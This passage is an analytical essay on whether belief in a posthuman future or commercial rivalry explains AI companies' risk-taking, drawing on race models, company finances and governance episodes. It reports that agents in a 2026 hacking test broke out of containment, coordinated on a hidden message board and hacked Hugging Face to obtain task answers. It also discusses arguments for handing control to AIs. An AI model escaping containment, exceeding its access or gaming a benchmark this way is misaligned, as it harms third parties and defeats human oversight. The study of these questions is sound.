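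Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, describes a different way for belief to make people careless. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race to build the most powerful technology ever "care less about the damage" they do along the way. He doubts that the companies can build superintelligence, but his claim about their motives does not depend on whether they can.

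Belief in a vast future can make smaller harms look trivial. A hacked company can seem hardly to matter next to the potential lives that Bostrom counts as lost with each second of delay. But the belief cannot excuse every danger, because an accident that killed everyone would destroy that future too. It is a mistake to dismiss the damage because the future is so large, then forget how large it is when deciding how fast to go. On Bostrom's own reasoning, even a tiny reduction in existential risk is worth three months of delay. A small accident may be a sign that a larger one is possible.

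Newport's example is a series of hacking tests that OpenAI ran in the summer of 2026. The tests used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a weakness in software. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had broken out of the test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the tasks. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

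According to Newport, OpenAI took a common kind of AI agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released a mass of them into "poorly fenced digital wilds". He thinks the company did so because it was desperate for progress on a test it considered a milestone toward superintelligence.

OpenAI gives another reason for removing restrictions. It wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them from attempting dangerous hacking, which would have hidden some of their ability. OpenAI says it used the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It also tried to contain the agents by giving the test environment no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unreported software flaw.

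But the purpose of the test does not excuse everything described in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents, and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert on 27 June led staff to the message board again, and that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system and resumed testing. On 8 July the agents regained access to the internet, and by 11 July they were running code on Hugging Face's servers.

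OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not use it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring the models would not have lowered their scores, so the aim of measuring their full abilities cannot explain why OpenAI did not do it.

Newport is therefore right that OpenAI was careless, but its carelessness does not show a motive. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how important the message board was. Such failures to pass on information also happen in organisations with no interest in superintelligence. The decision on 27 June comes closest to what Newport describes, but he offers no evidence that the staff on call let the test continue because they thought humanity's future depended on it. He relies on conversations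 with unnamed people connected to the companies.

Newport concedes that OpenAI's interest in selling shares to the public may have created pressure to do well on the benchmark. A prototype that will never go on sale is a poor advertisement, but researchers can use what they learn from it in later products. Competition can also lead companies to take serious risks when futurism plays no part. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives two examples. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Boeing's managers played down a known flaw in the 737 MAX's flight control system, and two crashes killed 346 people.

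Anthropic and Meta later said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. Accidents at three companies suggest a common cause, but it could be competition, the difficulty of containing capable agents, or the pursuit of superintelligence, since Meta is pursuing it too. OpenAI paused some training afterwards, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A company that thought every week mattered on a cosmic scale would have found this hard to accept, but several state attorneys general were taking an interest by then, so the pause doesn't settle the matter. Ordinary carelessness and commercial pressure explain the episode at least as well as Newport's theory does.

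### If careful people should build it first

One of Newport's readers defended OpenAI's tests by arguing that competitors, criminals or hostile states would use such agents anyway, so OpenAI had to learn how to make them safe. The same argument can justify building superintelligence, on the reasoning that if someone will build it anyway, it should be someone careful. In a statement quoted by TechSpot, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, described insiders who believe that they "must do it themselves, despite the risk".

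An example with invented numbers shows how this could count against the three months of testing. Suppose a careful company would build superintelligence with a 10% chance of catastrophe and its rival with a 20% chance. The rival has a 30% chance of finishing first, so the overall risk is 13%. The extra testing would cut the careful company's risk to 9% but raise the rival's chance of finishing first to 50%. The overall risk would then be 14.5%, so the company could cite safety as its reason for refusing the safety team's request.

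Now suppose the company is wrong about being safer, and its rival's risk is also 10%. The same delay would reduce the overall risk from 10% to 9.5%, so the testing should go ahead. The decision therefore depends on whether the company really is safer than its rival, which its own staff are badly placed to judge. They know their own precautions in detail but their rival's only from outside, and their careers and shares depend on the answer. The calculation also treats the rival's speed as fixed, but a careful company that joins the race may make everyone else hurry.

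Being more careful than a rival may not be enough, either. Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within the next decade and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. He added that the risk from present models is low and that he thinks Anthropic is trying its best. His position is consistent if he believes others would do worse, but it would be hard to justify if Anthropic could persuade its rivals to stop or if its own progress were speeding them up.

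Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, rejects the whole argument. He thinks the only morally valid option for companies that truly expect their products to cause such harm is to stop immediately. Stopping would keep a company from causing the disaster itself, and for many people that is reason enough, but it would not save anyone if a more reckless company then caused it. According to openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told the Canadian parliament that the chief executives are scared of what they are a few years from building and want somebody to defuse the race, but generally do not believe anyone can.

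In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon similarly says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private. If he and Krueger are right, some people who use this argument are frightened and see no alternative. They need not care about posthumans or the far future, since someone who only wants their own children to survive could reason the same way if they expected superintelligence soon. The argument can therefore lead a company to take greater risks, but this would be only weak evidence for the charge against longtermism or transhumanism.

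### If human control is itself a loss

In Hendrycks's most alarming scenario, the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in control of every part of society. Utilitarians who think that AIs with broadly utilitarian values would make better decisions than human leaders might object to this as "lock-in", or fixing a bad arrangement in place. They might then be tempted to release AIs that could take control, even at some risk of human extinction.

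The safety team might want the three months to make sure that humans can always overrule the model or shut it down. A colleague who regards permanent human control as a loss would have reason to hope that this work fails. A colleague who raised only the other three objections would still want the tests to succeed if the company ran them.

Hendrycks cites Matthew Adelstein and Tom Davidson as evidence that utilitarians are interested in giving control to AIs. Adelstein has been a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, and Davidson is a senior research fellow there. Hendrycks does not say that either works for an AI company.

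Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, as Hendrycks says. He expects them to be more virtuous and intelligent than people, much faster, and willing to change their values after careful moral reflection. He opposes even a human veto, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves. He says he favours what Dan Faggella calls a "worthy successor".

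However, Hendrycks leaves out the conditions, which Adelstein puts in his subtitle, "Once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested." Adelstein wants strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. He wants them to prove themselves in lower-stakes work, such as running a company, and then advise humans on important decisions before taking over. If the handover came early, he would ideally want a legal process for humans to take power back. Humans could keep the solar system while AIs managed more distant resources.

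The change would also happen in public. Adelstein favours methods such as giving AIs political rights, and he suggests that governments could require models from several companies to agree on a plan before giving the models power. An employee who secretly released a model would violate nearly all of this. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), writing in July for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, also called the danger that misaligned AI will destroy humanity "certainly a serious risk".

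Still, parts of Adelstein's essay support Hendrycks's concern. Adelstein says that we should not hand over power until we have solved alignment, "or unless the alternative is worse". The alternative is that humans keep control, and he expects that nobody would then guide the future towards any moral goal. He guesses that such a future would have less than a tenth of the value of one built on a compromise between reasonable moral views, which would itself have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future. Human control would then be worth less than 1% of the best future.

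On those figures, a handover with a 90% chance of destroying everything of value and a 10% chance of the best future would be more than ten times as good as permanent human control. Adelstein does not draw this conclusion. For a total utilitarian who accepted his guesses, the gamble would make sense only if human control would otherwise be permanent. If it would not, humans could wait to hand over power until the AIs had passed his tests, and on the total view even a long delay would lose almost no value.

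A believer's conduct could depend on how easily they think people will change their minds later. Adelstein is "somewhat worried" about short-term measures to prevent a handover because he thinks they make a handover less likely ever to happen. An impatient employee who mistook an ordinary safety rule for permanent lock-in could persuade themselves to do something reckless. In Hendrycks's scenario, though, the losing side could campaign for another vote.

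*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) makes a narrower comparison, between an AI that seizes control of the world and a person or small group that uses AI to do so. Hendrycks acknowledges that the comparison is not with a democracy. The remark he quotes, "humans suck", comes from rough notes that Davidson posted in January 2025. In the version that Forethought revised that May, Davidson drops the remark and calls AI takeover "a serious risk", though he still leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse.

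He argues that companies train AIs to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness, and that anyone willing to take over the world would probably be more callous than most people. But he also gives reasons for the opposite view. An AI that seized power would be one whose safety training had at least partly failed. Future models may also learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, with a smaller share of their training devoted to kindness.

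In the LessWrong replies to Davidson, one reader objected that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants everybody dead. Another answered that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, and that a dictator who could replace people with more agreeable machines might do it. A company that accepted Davidson's conclusion might spend more on preventing its executives from misusing a model and less on preventing the model from seizing power. This could be a serious mistake, but Davidson is comparing two disasters, and his preference for one gives nobody a reason to cause it.

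### Personal ties and recorded decisions

Hendrycks connects these ideas to the companies mainly through people's careers and relationships. He names Dario Amodei, who once shared a house with Holden Karnofsky; Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who is married to Karnofsky; and Amanda Askell, who heads Anthropic's personality alignment team and was formerly married to William MacAskill. He says that effective altruists have preferentially hired fellow utilitarians at other companies too. He concludes that utilitarianism in the industry is a severe "insider threat", more dangerous than accelerationism because its compassionate language makes it easier to promote openly. He suggests that the US government could block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies once AI can do more of the research.

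An insider threat is someone who has access to a system and is willing to misuse it. The people Hendrycks names have access, but their relationships are very weak evidence of what they would be willing to do. Spouses can disagree about ethics, and a former marriage is even weaker evidence. The hiring pattern would matter more, since a team of like-minded people may not challenge a shared mistake. But many of these people chose to work on alignment, an unlikely career for someone who was happy for AI to escape human control.

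But alignment staff do influence which values a model learns, and a company's published rules for its models are better evidence than its employees' marriages. Adelstein praises a passage in which Anthropic hopes its model, Claude, will follow a "true, universal ethics", if one exists. If that ethics turned out to be total utilitarianism, Claude might care no more about humans than about equally happy machines. If there is no such ethics, Anthropic wants Claude to follow the consensus that humanity's moral traditions would grow towards, and failing that, ideals such as honesty and harmlessness. The passage is about Claude's values and does not put Claude in charge of anything.

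Effective altruists who discussed Hendrycks's essay in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* disagreed about whether it was fair. The person who shared it thought it was well informed. Another participant said it made effective altruists sound happy for humans to die out if happy AIs replaced them, whereas the movement worries about human extinction "almost obsessively". They added that utilitarians may want humans to survive because AIs might be incapable of wellbeing, or might suffer. They also complained that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its conclusions, and said slave owners would have disliked them too.

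Effective altruists may describe their movement too favourably, but one of its internal critics gives a similar account of its priorities. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett says he disagrees with most effective altruists about whether to accelerate AI or slow it down, and complains that slowing it down has become a "sacred" value for them. He still considers himself an effective altruist, and he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate the economy. His case shows that the movement's principles can lead someone to favour speeding up AI, though he regards himself as an exception.

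Only one of the four arguments, that careful people should build AI first, clearly appears in the record of a major decision. Altman made it to Musk when he proposed starting OpenAI, and it also fits Anthropic's founding. No public email, court testimony or incident report appears to show a company cutting short its tests because machines would make up for the loss of humanity, or because humans ought not to stay in control. The lack of such a record is only moderate evidence that nobody has reasoned this way. Altman could email his argument to Musk, who feared AI, because it sounded responsible, but an employee who thought human extinction acceptable would have good reason not to write that down.

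## Explanations in which the beliefs do no work

A company might refuse its safety team three more months of testing only because it wants to beat a competitor to market. If that motive is enough to explain what AI companies do, their developers' beliefs about posthumans may be sincere but make no difference. Another explanation is that people build AI for ordinary reasons, such as money or curiosity, and only afterwards adopt a philosophy that makes them feel better about it.

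### A race between two firms

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition could produce a disaster that none of the competitors wants. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20% chance of causing one.

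Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

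*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1.

If two firms start with a safety level of 90%, with μ and *e* both equal to 1, each has a 50% chance of winning and so a 45% chance of building a successful AI. If one cuts its safety to 80%, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its chance of success to 47.6%, so it gains from the cut. The other firm then has a reason to cut too. They stop at 50%, because a firm that went down to 40% alone would reduce its chance of success from 25% to 23.8%. By then, each firm's chance of success has fallen from 45% to 25%, and the risk of disaster has risen from 10% to 50%.

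The risk of disaster depends on the number of firms, on how much they mind losing, and on what they know about each other. These are the model's results when μ is 1:

| Firms | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows anyone's capability | Everyone knows everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a firm that sees a rival close behind has to hurry. In 2013, Armstrong and his co-authors thought developers were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be. Companies now compare benchmark scores in public, so the right-hand column is probably more realistic. Extra firms generally add risk, but they can lower it slightly if each firm knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak firms take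 chances, and a weak firm is less likely to win a crowded race.

When everyone's capability is public, the leading firm's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to full safety. In other words, the firm uses its lead to take precautions. The blogger Scott Alexander defends a very similar plan on supposedly altruistic grounds. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that if governments cannot agree on a global pause, careful AI companies should get ahead of careless rivals, stop for as long as the lead lasts, perhaps two or six months, and use the time to make their systems safe. "SURA" is his name for the opposing view that such companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness.

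In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects that Alexander's plan is functionally the same as one from an openly domineering American entrepreneur. The reasoning behind both is that powerful AI is dangerous, so the good guys should build it first. The plans would differ at the end if the entrepreneur kept going while Alexander's companies stopped. Even then, a selfish leader in the race model would also spend its lead on safety, because it doesn't want a disaster either. Outsiders might never learn which of two such companies had the noble motives.

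### Where beliefs could enter the race

The race model gives good reason to doubt that only a strange philosophy could make intelligent people gamble with everyone's lives. But it takes the enmity between firms, *e*, as given, and ordinary commercial rivalry should not produce much of it. An executive who loses a market to a competitor is still alive and probably rich, so one who expected an AI disaster to kill them should much prefer a rival's success to a disaster. That preference means a low *e* and, with only two or three firms, fairly little danger.

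So profit alone leads to a very dangerous race mainly if executives don't expect a disaster, or think it will happen to other people. Executives who take extinction seriously need a reason beyond profit to fear losing the race. For OpenAI's founders, that reason was the prospect of an AGI dictatorship.

The result would also change if firms approved of machine successors. Suppose two firms each value a rival's success at 0.2, which makes *e* 0.8 and the risk of disaster 37.5% when neither knows its own or the other's capability. If both then decide that a disaster that leaves flourishing machines behind is also worth 0.2, they consider defeat and disaster equally bad, and the risk rises to 50%. Competition and belief can therefore add to each other's effects.

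The model is also limited to a single race with one prize, and it includes no regulators and no customers who might avoid a dangerous product. In the model, precautions always slow developers down, whereas in practice some safety research has made AI more useful. Training with human feedback, for example, helped turn language models into products that people would pay for.

### Revenue, losses and spending commitments

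The companies were under clear commercial pressure in 2026. Anthropic's revenue from July to September was $17 billion, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its operating expenses were $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million the quarter before. The company mainly blames short-term contracts for computing power, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Lower prices and discounts, possibly a response to competitors' price cuts, also reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million.

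OpenAI earned less and lost far more. Its revenue rose by almost 50% to $10 billion in the same quarter, according to *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* in The Information. Its operating loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). In February it had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT, a step Altman had once called a last resort. The Wall Street Journal wrote that the company "remains far off from profitability" (quoted in Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*).

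Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its current losses. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due, before any other expenses. Anthropic also has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it would not run out of money next year, but it can't meet the whole commitment without growing a great deal. A three-month delay is expensive for a company in that position, whatever its executives believe about the far future.

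These figures establish a strong motive but don't show that it decided any particular case. They also provide little evidence about earlier years. In 2015 OpenAI had no product to rush to market, and its founders were asking for donations. A company signs contracts on this scale only if it expects AI to become far more valuable than it is now, but a twelvefold increase in revenue in a single year could lead someone to expect that without any beliefs about a post-human future.

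### Companies whose leaders are not believers

If profit and rivalry are enough to explain the risks AI developers take, companies run by people with no particular interest in the far future should behave much like OpenAI and Anthropic. Several such companies exist. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has long dismissed talk of extinction. However, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed a public statement that year calling for the reduction of extinction risk from AI to be a global priority.

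AI companies can be compared by when they published a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in February 2025, shortly before a deadline they had accepted at an international summit in Seoul. The Chinese company DeepSeek had not published a comparable framework when it released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, which allowed anyone to download and run it.

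Published safety tests follow the same pattern less closely. OpenAI and Anthropic have usually released test results with their major models. But Meta also published tests in 2024 of whether Llama 3 would help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and Amazon published an evaluation of its Nova Premier model for similar dangers in 2025. xAI did worse than Amazon, although its owner, Musk, has worried about extinction for more than a decade. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published one the following month.

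The pace of releases is even less closely related to belief. In 2025, Anthropic and DeepSeek each released new or updated models about six times. Meta released one new generation of Llama, in April, and it disappointed many developers.

This comparison is some evidence against the charge that far-future beliefs make companies reckless. If they did, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been slower than Amazon and Meta to write down their precautions, but they were faster. However, these safety frameworks are only promises, and the companies that published them first were also building the most capable models. A leading company with a good framework may endanger people more than a lagging company with none. The comparison also covers fewer than ten companies, which differ in much besides their leaders' opinions. For example, Meta makes its money from advertising and gave its models away, while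 Microsoft could rely on OpenAI's models instead of training its own.

The other companies have also been influenced by the believers. Amazon opened a laboratory for AGI in December 2024. Zuckerberg announced in July 2025 that Meta would pursue "personal superintelligence", and Microsoft set up a superintelligence team that November under Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also describes AGI as his aim. This is good evidence that a company can now join the race without a longtermist or a transhumanist in charge, but poor evidence that the same race would exist if there had never been any such people.

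### How the work could produce the belief

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who also criticised Bostrom's 2026 paper, thinks successionism spreads because it relieves a conflict that AI developers feel. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit (2025) observes that most people who make AI more capable know the basic argument for its dangers, which is that if minds much more powerful than ours appear, it is hard to see why we would stay in control. The conflict arises because these people are bringing such minds closer but, like almost everybody, want to think of themselves as good.

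Other discomforts add to this one. It is sad to imagine human work and achievement becoming irrelevant, and frightening to think about extinction. People dislike being on the losing side of history. They have also grown up with new technology that usually improved life, so they find it hard to accept that AGI might not. Kulveit expects the strain to grow as AGI approaches and to be greatest for the people working closest to it.

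People then come across ideas that could relieve the strain, and pass on the ones that do. The most successful would lead a developer to believe that building AI is heroic, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism supports all three beliefs. Kulveit describes it as a remix of older material, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against prejudice towards other species, and Moravec's idea that robots are our children. Claims of inevitability also help relieve the strain. Kulveit quotes an essay by Matthew Barnett and two colleagues at Mechanize, who argue that the only real choice is whether to hasten the automation of work or wait for others to begin it.

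Kulveit acknowledges that successionism is one of the less common ways to resolve the conflict. Developers can also tell themselves that the risk is low, that they need to be near the technology to make it safe, or that it is better if the good guys build it. On his account, the argument that careful people should build the technology first, which is prominent in the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, may resolve the same conflict for people with more conventional views.

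He offers no data for any of this. He could be right about the psychology but wrong about how many people it affects. Researchers could test his account by surveying the same people about replacement before they join a laboratory and again a few years later. If he is right, more of them should accept replacement after they start the work, especially those who privately think the work is dangerous.

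A reader on LessWrong objected that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. Such an essay could say that worrying about extinction can also make someone a hero, give them an important job and surround them with admiring friends. The same reader thought it was bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about how ideas of doom spread, and that he had unpublished notes on the subject. Another reader called the essay a brilliant analysis of how people come to endanger the human race.

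The objection has some support from inside the safety community. The essay *What just happened?* describes people who accepted consequentialist arguments for building AGI carefully but were committed to almost never calling out the misuse of those arguments. It adds that the community hardly criticised AGI companies until recently. Such restraint would suit safety researchers who wanted to keep their friends and influence at these companies. But a convenient belief can still be true, so this doesn't tell us whether AI is dangerous or whether machines would make good successors.

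Kulveit still considers successionism dangerous because it provides "moral cover". A developer who adopts the belief after joining a company did not join because of it, but might have resigned without it.

### Visions of AGI and corporate authority

Some scholars think grand visions of the future also help the companies by persuading outsiders to give them authority and money. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) compares two essays by rival chief executives from the autumn of 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Altman's essay confidently predicts the future in about a thousand words. Amodei's is ten times as long, full of qualifications, and imagines the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.

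Barkett finds the same four moves in both. Each writer says he is not a prophet, then prophesies anyway. Each presents AGI as the next stage of human history. Each acknowledges risks but fits them into a hopeful story. Each also implies that companies like his own are indispensable, but does not present them as businesses. Because competitors normally have reason to distinguish themselves from one another, Barkett attributes the resemblance at least partly to the two men's shared position as heads of private companies that need public permission to do something enormous.

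If that is right, Altman's and Amodei's essays are weak evidence of what either man privately believes, because anyone in the job might have written something similar. But Barkett chose two essays of the same kind, published within weeks of each other. He didn't study whether readers believed them or compare them with essays by executives in other industries. Barkett also rejects the idea that such visions are merely a sales technique. He thinks an executive who writes about the fate of civilisation is partly creating the role of steward of humanity's future, and then acquires the interests that go with it.

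Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, focuses more on investors. Ordinary hype fails when a product arrives and disappoints people, but "deep hype" promises a transformation of civilisation too distant for anyone to check in time, so investment continues. Venture capitalists benefit because their business is making large bets on things that do not exist yet. Beliefs still matter in this account, since Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the hype advances a longtermist and anti-regulatory programme and lets investors present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty.

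Promises that could not be checked explain the industry's early funding better than its current income. Customers who paid Anthropic $17 billion in three months were buying something they could already use. The $895 billion in spending commitments still depends heavily on what AI will become, but investors can now compare that expectation with actual sales.

### What the leaders feared before they had companies

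A simpler version of this suspicion is that AI executives talk about extinction because it is good for business. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. In *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, Legum (2026) thought the essay's proposals were relatively weak and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered critics of this kind in October. He lists the advantages that cynics see in warnings of doom: the warnings make the product sound powerful, distract people from present harms, and might persuade governments to ban everyone except a few large companies. He replies partly that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. In Katja Grace's 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, more than half put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe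 at 10% or more. Others have risked their own money to speak out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's evidence about timing is more relevant to the causal claim. Amodei discussed the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky, Holden Karnofsky and others on 27 October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He was then a biophysicist at Stanford and had no AI company to promote. When Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published a record of the conversation, it introduced Amodei as a member of the effective altruism community (MIRI 2014).

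Amodei also seems calmer in the record than in Alexander's summary. Yudkowsky described an AI that was told to maximise smiling faces and covered the universe with them. Amodei and another participant found this kind of failure implausible. Amodei also expected that it would not be too hard to examine the inner workings of a question-answering AI, and that it would be relatively easy to get people to rally behind safety. He had certainly thought about the danger by 2013, but the published summary doesn't include how large he believed it was.

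In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and he hoped they could be made to cooperate. He hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that a coalition of laboratories might prevent such a race. Hedley later recalled that Greg Brockman kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Alexander takes the story from the New Yorker. It is one man's memory of a meeting, but it supports Alexander's claim that Amodei was sincere. It also supports the view that rivalry decides what happens, and Alexander says that Brockman's side usually won.

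Altman also wrote about his fears before OpenAI was founded, as *Linkpost Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* notes. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) reports that in June of that year he told an audience that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies", and that he might spend $100 billion on AI safety research if he were president. Altman was running a start-up investment firm at the time, so he had some interest in great companies, but he was not yet selling an AI.

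This is strong evidence against the theory that the companies invented the fear, but much weaker evidence against Kulveit's theory, which is about how people come to accept being replaced. Developers feel the conflict he describes only if they already think AI is dangerous, and Alexander shows that Amodei and Altman did.

Altman's later writing provides a small test. In the 2015 post he wrote that evolution might eliminate humans if they were no longer the fittest species, and that "we should fight it". Two years later, with OpenAI running, he was more resigned. He wrote in *The Merge* that the joining of humans and machines "probably cannot be stopped" and was probably humanity's best-case scenario, and that otherwise humans might be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and fade away. The Nation (2026) dates this post to 2017 and contrasts it with Altman's recent statement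 that he wants to build tools that elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

Kulveit's theory predicts that fear comes first and acceptance later. But Altman was proposing a merger as a way to avoid being replaced, so he had not become a successionist. In his May 2015 email to Musk, he had also treated AI as unstoppable while proposing a new laboratory. His sense of inevitability therefore appeared at about the same time as his plan to build AI himself, and either could have led to the other. His newest statement, made while people were losing jobs to AI, may reflect his audience more than his philosophy.

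### Why the companies chose this goal

Rivalry explains why a company in a race hurries, but not why it entered that particular race. A company that only wanted money could have improved image recognition for years without any interest in general intelligence. The race model doesn't explain the choice either, because its teams already want to build a powerful AI and believe that the first one will be transformative. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI held that belief before they started their companies.

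The reply now describes the present less accurately. A model that can write code, answer customers and read contracts is worth more than three separate programs, so companies have a good commercial reason to make AI general. They might eventually have found that reason on their own by adding one useful ability after another. But that would have taken longer, and it would not have required anyone to promise, before there was a product, that the result would be smarter than everyone alive.

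## Decisions in which belief and commercial interest pulled apart

A company might release a powerful model early because its leaders want a posthuman future or because they want the revenue. Either motive would be enough, so observers can't tell from the release which one mattered. Decisions are more informative when belief and commercial interest would lead to different choices, because the company's choice is then some evidence of which was stronger.

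The claim that far-future beliefs make developers reckless would be easiest to support with a risky decision that was bad for business. For example, executives who wanted AI to be free of human rule might give away a model they thought nobody could control, even though their company would lose sales and invite lawsuits. If a company instead gave up money because its leaders feared a catastrophe, that would suggest their beliefs made them more careful. But longtermists share this fear with everyone who simply wants to go on living, so even a costly pause need not come from concern for the far future.

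### OpenAI's board and Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to the mission of benefiting humanity and could overrule investors. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Altman. They were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who both had ties to effective altruism. Keeping Altman was better for business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, and employees were preparing to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

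Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who would follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. In an open letter, they accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever, who had changed his mind, also signed. Within five days Altman had a deal to return, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

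The directors probably did not act on a belief about the far future, though. They said at the time only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust and not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has since said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so safety may have been part of the distrust. The episode is better evidence that the board's formal authority to put the mission above profit was ineffective against investors and staff who wanted Altman back, some for the money and some out of loyalty.

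Anthropic dropped a safeguard it had set for itself, without a public dispute. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required precautions in place before its models reached the next level of dangerous ability. The third version of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 February 2026, no longer includes that commitment.

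Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in dropping its safety promise. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, and Semafor reports that an executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Fear of catastrophe could have been a reason to keep the promise or to drop it. Keeping it would have stopped Anthropic from building a model it could not make safe. However, Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

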